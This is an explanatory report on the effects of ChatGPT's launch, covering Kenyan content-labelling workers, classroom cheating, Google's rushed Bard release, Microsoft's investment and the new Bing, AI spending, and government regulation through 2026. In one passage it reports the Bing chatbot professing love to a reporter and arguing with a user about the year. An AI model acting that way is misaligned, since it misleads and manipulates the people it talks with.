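OpenAI needed labelled examples to train a filter that could detect and block the worst content. From November 2021, the company sent tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing firm whose workers in Kenya labelled them as violence, hate speech or sexual abuse. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, described the work using internal documents, payslips and interviews with four of the workers.

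OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 in total and agreed to pay it $12.50 an hour. The roughly three dozen workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Kenya has no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Three of the workers said they had to read between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, many of them graphic descriptions of abuse. All four workers who described the job said it had scarred them mentally, and one suffered recurring visions. They said the counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful.

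Sama disputed much of this. It said the target was 70 passages a shift, pay after tax ranged from $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, and workers could see licensed therapists individually at any time. It said the $12.50 also covered overheads and supervisors' pay. OpenAI confirmed that the labels had gone into a tool it later built into ChatGPT. It said it had set no productivity targets and had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty. It also said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

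Sama's contracts with OpenAI ended early after it collected violent and sexual images for OpenAI in a separate project, apparently unrelated to ChatGPT. Sama said that OpenAI had added illegal categories to its instructions after work began. OpenAI said it had never wanted images of child abuse, blamed a miscommunication and said it had not opened the files. Managers instead told workers that Sama wanted to avoid more bad publicity after TIME exposed conditions among its Facebook moderators in February 2022. Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months earlier than planned. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid tasks and some lost their jobs.

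The labelling ended about eight months before OpenAI decided to launch ChatGPT, so the hurry of November 2022 did not cause it. Better pay might have prevented some of the harm, at very little cost to OpenAI. The company put the final value of the work at about $150,000, which at $12.50 an hour is 12,000 hours. By TIME's figures, doubling every worker's take-home pay would have cost less than $25,000.

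Sama announced in January 2023 that it would stop all work with sensitive content, and planned to finish by March. TIME's earlier reporting on Facebook led to a lawsuit in Kenya and a vote by workers to unionise, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In July 2023, former workers on the OpenAI project petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate conditions on the project, The Guardian reported.

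### Schools and universities

OpenAI's list of ChatGPT's limitations did not mention homework. ChatGPT was released a few weeks before the end of the autumn term and could write a passable essay in seconds. This was a problem for teachers even when the essay was accurate, and unlike the other early problems, it would have been worse with a better model.

New York City's education department, which runs the largest school system in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on its networks and devices in early January 2023, citing harm to learning and doubts about the chatbot's accuracy. Students could still use it at home or on their phones. In May, the schools chancellor, David Banks, dropped the ban, writing in the education news outlet Chalkbeat that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers. In January, Sciences Po, a university in Paris, also forbade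 students to use ChatGPT for written or oral work without disclosing it, except in courses where a teacher allowed it, with penalties up to expulsion.

OpenAI tried to address the problem at the end of January by releasing a tool for detecting AI-written text. By the company's own figures, the tool caught only 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and OpenAI withdrew it in July because of its low accuracy. If OpenAI had warned schools a term in advance, teachers would have had time to change their assignments, but it expected so few users that it had no reason to think of doing so.

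Early surveys did not find the wave of cheating that many teachers feared. Victor Lee and Denise Pope at Stanford surveyed students at American high schools. Before the launch, 60% to 70% admitted to some form of cheating in the previous month, and in 2023 the share was about the same or slightly lower. The answers were anonymous and came from a limited number of schools, and many students had barely tried the chatbot that year.

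Later data is less reassuring. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, surveyed about 1,000 undergraduates in 2025 and found that 88% had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. Much of this was legitimate, such as asking for an explanation of a concept, but 18% had put AI-written text directly into their work. Records the Guardian collected from British universities showed 5.1 proven cases of AI cheating per 1,000 students in 2023–24, up from 1.6 the year before. Ordinary plagiarism fell over a similar period. Some students had probably just changed methods, and universities catch only a fraction of AI use, so the records cannot show whether cheating rose overall.

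Some institutions have gone back to bans. Hicks reported in November 2026 that Berkeley's law school now bars AI for most coursework. In a survey that summer, 96% of summer associates at law firms, who are mostly law students, said they used AI at work.

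## How rivals and governments responded

### Google's code red

In 2021 Google made more than 80% of its revenue from digital advertising, much of it beside search results, and people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on an ad. In December 2022 Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that ChatGPT's release had led Google's management to declare a "code red". A memo and an audio recording showed that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had upended the work of many groups. Google moved people from research, Trust and Safety, and other teams to build AI products in time for a conference in May.

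At an all-staff meeting that month, Google employees asked whether the company was losing its edge, and executives answered that they did not plan to rush, according to Gizmodo. Jeff Dean, the head of AI, said that wrong information would damage Google's reputation more than a small start-up's. But CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* quotes a memo instructing the team behind Google's LaMDA chatbot to work on a response to ChatGPT, which "takes precedence over other projects" in the short term. By late January, employees were testing a chatbot called Apprentice Bard.

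Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its own chatbot. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which a telescope in Chile had taken in 2004. Reuters pointed out the error on 8 February, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value that day. *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) attributed the fall to the mistake. *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (Coulter and Bensinger) blamed both the mistake and a company event that had failed to impress investors. Android Authority reported that an employee's meme on an internal message board called the Bard launch and a recent round of layoffs "rushed, botched, and myopic".

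Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) provides better evidence of lowered standards, drawing on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, discussed the scores Google uses to judge whether products are ready for release. She told the group that upheld the company's AI principles that 80% or 85% on fairness might be enough for a launch, although child safety still required 100%. Employees said that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive faults in anything labelled an "experiment". The label "research preview" had given OpenAI much the same protection.

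Employees who tested Bard before its release found that it gave dangerous advice about landing a plane and scuba diving. In February one of them wrote, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in March Gennai overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team, who had concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to the public later that month.

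The two accounts differ over who made the decision, but in both, Google released Bard after its own reviewers had advised against it. Some employees thought the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors. The ethics staff's troubles began before ChatGPT, going back at least to 2020 and 2021, when Google pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team.

Pichai later said he was not the one who used the phrase "code red", but did not deny that it happened, according to Fortune. In his fullest account, given on stage in the autumn of 2025, he said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). He added that the chatbot still had many problems in late 2022 and that people would not have accepted such a product from Google. He also said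 ChatGPT's launch had excited him because he knew "the window had shifted", NDTV reported. His memory of being excited is flattering, given the emergency, but the rest of his account fits the record. Google had a working chatbot, thought it unfit for release and released one anyway less than four months after ChatGPT.

### Microsoft's investment and the new Bing

Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI on 23 January 2023, reportedly worth $10 billion. The companies had been negotiating since long before ChatGPT's launch, although the investment looked like a reaction to it. On 21 October 2022, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) relayed reports by The Information and The Wall Street Journal that a deal was close. Fortune reported that documents sent to investors gave the end of 2022 as the target for completing a funding round.

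Microsoft and OpenAI began negotiating even earlier, in the summer of 2022, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from *Musk v. Altman*. Mira Murati, then a vice-president of OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the goal people in the company cited most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Microsoft's leaders needed to see that figure to justify the next investment, of up to $10 billion. At the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer produced an April 2022 email in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, worried that Microsoft would become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. GeekWire reported that he wrote it as Microsoft prepared to invest the $10 billion, so the company was probably already planning the deal internally in spring 2022.

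ChatGPT may have made Microsoft's investment in OpenAI easier to approve. In January 2023, Microsoft's president sent its board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Nadella testified that the money could have been lost, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). But the launch did not prompt Microsoft's plan to invest or determine the amount, and the company's fear of Google went back even further. In 2019, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that competitors' progress in AI made him "very, very worried". Confino (2024) described this email as the start of Microsoft's AI investment.

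Microsoft introduced the new Bing, a version of its search engine with a chatbot, on 7 February 2023. Work on it had also begun before ChatGPT's release. Jordi Ribas, who ran Bing's engineering, wrote that month that OpenAI had shared its next model, later released as GPT-4, with Microsoft the previous summer. Nadella told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google. Within days, the chatbot had professed love to a reporter and argued with a user about what year it was, and Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release. According to Local News Matters, Helen Toner testified that she learned Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without that board's approval.

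### Products, money and capability

Companies released products earlier because of ChatGPT. In December 2022 Google was telling employees it would not rush, but it announced Bard less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. By the end of March, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Baidu had all opened chatbots to at least some users. Microsoft's Bing chatbot would probably have come out at about the same time anyway. Google's chatbot came some months early, if Pichai is right, and Google also released far more than a chatbot. According to The Decoder, it planned more than 20 AI products for 2023 and wanted generative AI in every service with over a billion users within months.

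Google's code red was partly useful. A former employee told Bloomberg that before it, Google's engineers could hardly get access to the company's best models and often tested ideas on other firms' systems. Gaurav Nemade, who managed Google's chatbot work until 2020, saw "some positive changes" in the pressure from OpenAI. But delaying Bard by a few months would have harmed Google's users little, and might have given the reviewers who objected to it time to be heard.

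The effect on investment is harder to measure. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 put private investment in generative AI at $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, while private investment in AI as a whole fell. Microsoft's deal, the largest early one, may account for a large share of that increase but does not count as evidence of ChatGPT's effect. Sales of AI chips are a better guide. Data-centre revenue at Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, rose from about $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to $47.5 billion the year after. Total capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft hardly moved in 2023, at roughly $150 billion, then rose to about $230 billion in 2024. So the companies first shifted their budgets towards AI and later enlarged them. They had been spending more on AI before November 2022, but nothing in the earlier trend suggests that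 Nvidia's sales would have tripled in a year. The most obvious explanation is that ChatGPT was popular and people would pay for it.

The evidence that ChatGPT's release directly affected the capability of AI models is weak. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, the biggest advance of the following year, before it released ChatGPT. Google merged its two AI laboratories in April 2023 under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and released Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, that December. Gemini roughly matched GPT-4, so a year of emergency effort by one of the world's richest companies had not advanced the state of the art much.

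ChatGPT more likely affected the pace of AI progress indirectly, through money. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. That growth did not speed up after ChatGPT, but each increase costs much more than the last, and companies might have had to slow down without the new revenue and investment. Epoch also found, in December 2025, that the best models' scores on its combined index of benchmarks had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The delay is about what one would expect if companies used money raised in 2023 to build data centres and then train models in them. But in 2024 companies also began training models to reason at length before answering, and the effects of the two causes cannot be separated using the index.

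Competition can also slow progress. OpenAI cited the "competitive landscape" when it withheld GPT-4's size and training methods from its technical report, which left other researchers with less to build on. According to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), a DeepMind employee said Google neglected agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software largely by itself, because it was busy defending search from ChatGPT.

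In an April 2026 interview, Hassabis agreed with his interviewer, Cleo Abram, that ChatGPT and the code red marked the point when his work turned from science to consumer products. He would have preferred scientists to build AGI together, as physicists do at CERN, understanding each step before taking the next, even if that took "maybe a decade or even two decades longer". According to McDowell (2026), he told an audience at Stanford in June that AI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and that he worried about a race to the bottom.

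Hassabis's estimate of a decade or two is compatible with Pichai's few months because they were considering different alternatives. Pichai described the same industry without ChatGPT's launch, while Hassabis described laboratories cooperating, which they were not doing in 2022. DeepMind and OpenAI had competed for years. Shivon Zilis testified that OpenAI's founders held many discussions in 2017 and 2018 about how not to "ignite" an arms race, according to *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Delaying ChatGPT would not have created the CERN-like collaboration Hassabis described, although it might have left more time to attempt one.

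When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these models, left Google in May 2023, he blamed Microsoft's new Bing, rather than ChatGPT, for forcing the company to race. He said Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year. By April 2025 he thought AI had developed even faster than he first expected, and pointed to how quickly AI agents were improving, according to Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. He also warned of an arms race driven by profit, but did not trace it to ChatGPT.

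OpenAI has since come under pressure itself. On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared his own code red. Goldman reported that Altman postponed other plans, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT and told staff that a new reasoning model would come out the following week.

### What governments did in 2023

Politicians paid much more attention to AI after ChatGPT. The 2024 AI Index counted 2,175 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world in 2023, up from 1,247 in 2022. Members of the US Congress proposed 181 bills related to AI, compared with 88 the year before, though almost none became law. According to the previous edition of the index, mentions fell slightly between 2021 and 2022, so the 2023 increase did not just continue an existing trend.

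Annual totals can't show how much of the rise was due to ChatGPT itself rather than to later events. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. These events were connected to ChatGPT. Most people who tried GPT-4 that spring did so through ChatGPT or Bing, and the letter would have had a smaller audience if its readers had never used a chatbot.

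Italy's response was the most clearly directed at ChatGPT. On 30 March its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access from the country. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. It also cited a leak of users' conversations and payment details ten days earlier. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age check and a form for objecting to the use of one's data. The authority acted under the EU's data protection regulation, which had applied since 2018. This somewhat supports the idea that society learns from early releases, though regulators could have asked the same questions before a hundred million people had signed up.

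The EU was already drafting its AI Act when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their use, such as hiring or policing, and had no rules for models with many possible uses. Member states spent much of 2022 trying to fill this gap. Their ambassadors approved a text covering "general purpose AI" on 18 November, 12 days before ChatGPT's release, and ministers adopted it on 6 December. OpenAI had also been lobbying EU officials before the release. Billy Perrigo later reported in TIME that the company had told them in September 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

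ChatGPT's release made rules for general-purpose AI a central part of the EU's AI Act. The member states' version had left the Commission to work out most of the obligations later. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties for developers of large models, including publishing a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with self-regulation, partly to protect European start-ups trying to catch up with OpenAI.

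The final Act, agreed in December 2023, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them and report incidents. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. ChatGPT made the subject urgent, but outside estimates put GPT-3.5, the model it launched with, well below that threshold and GPT-4 above it.

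Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 and proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models. Several senators welcomed the idea, but Congress never created the agency. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further than Congress. It required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold, and to share the results of safety tests. That requirement reflected worries about future models more than about the first ChatGPT. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, the administration had published a non-binding "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The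 export restrictions may have affected the AI race more than anything the administration did in response to ChatGPT.

Two days after the order, Britain opened an international summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the summit in June, soon after meeting the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", a concern much closer to those in the open letters than to worries about chatbots inventing sources or students using them for homework. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test advanced models.

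### What remains in late 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting requirement. That June, the American testing institute dropped "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still tests companies' models. Over further summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, the emphasis moved from safety towards investment and adoption. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration.

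The European rules have lasted best. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. The rules would still allow a launch like the one in November 2022. A company with a model the size of GPT-3.5 would have to prepare documentation and publish a summary of its training data, but it could release the chatbot on two weeks' notice without a regulator's permission.
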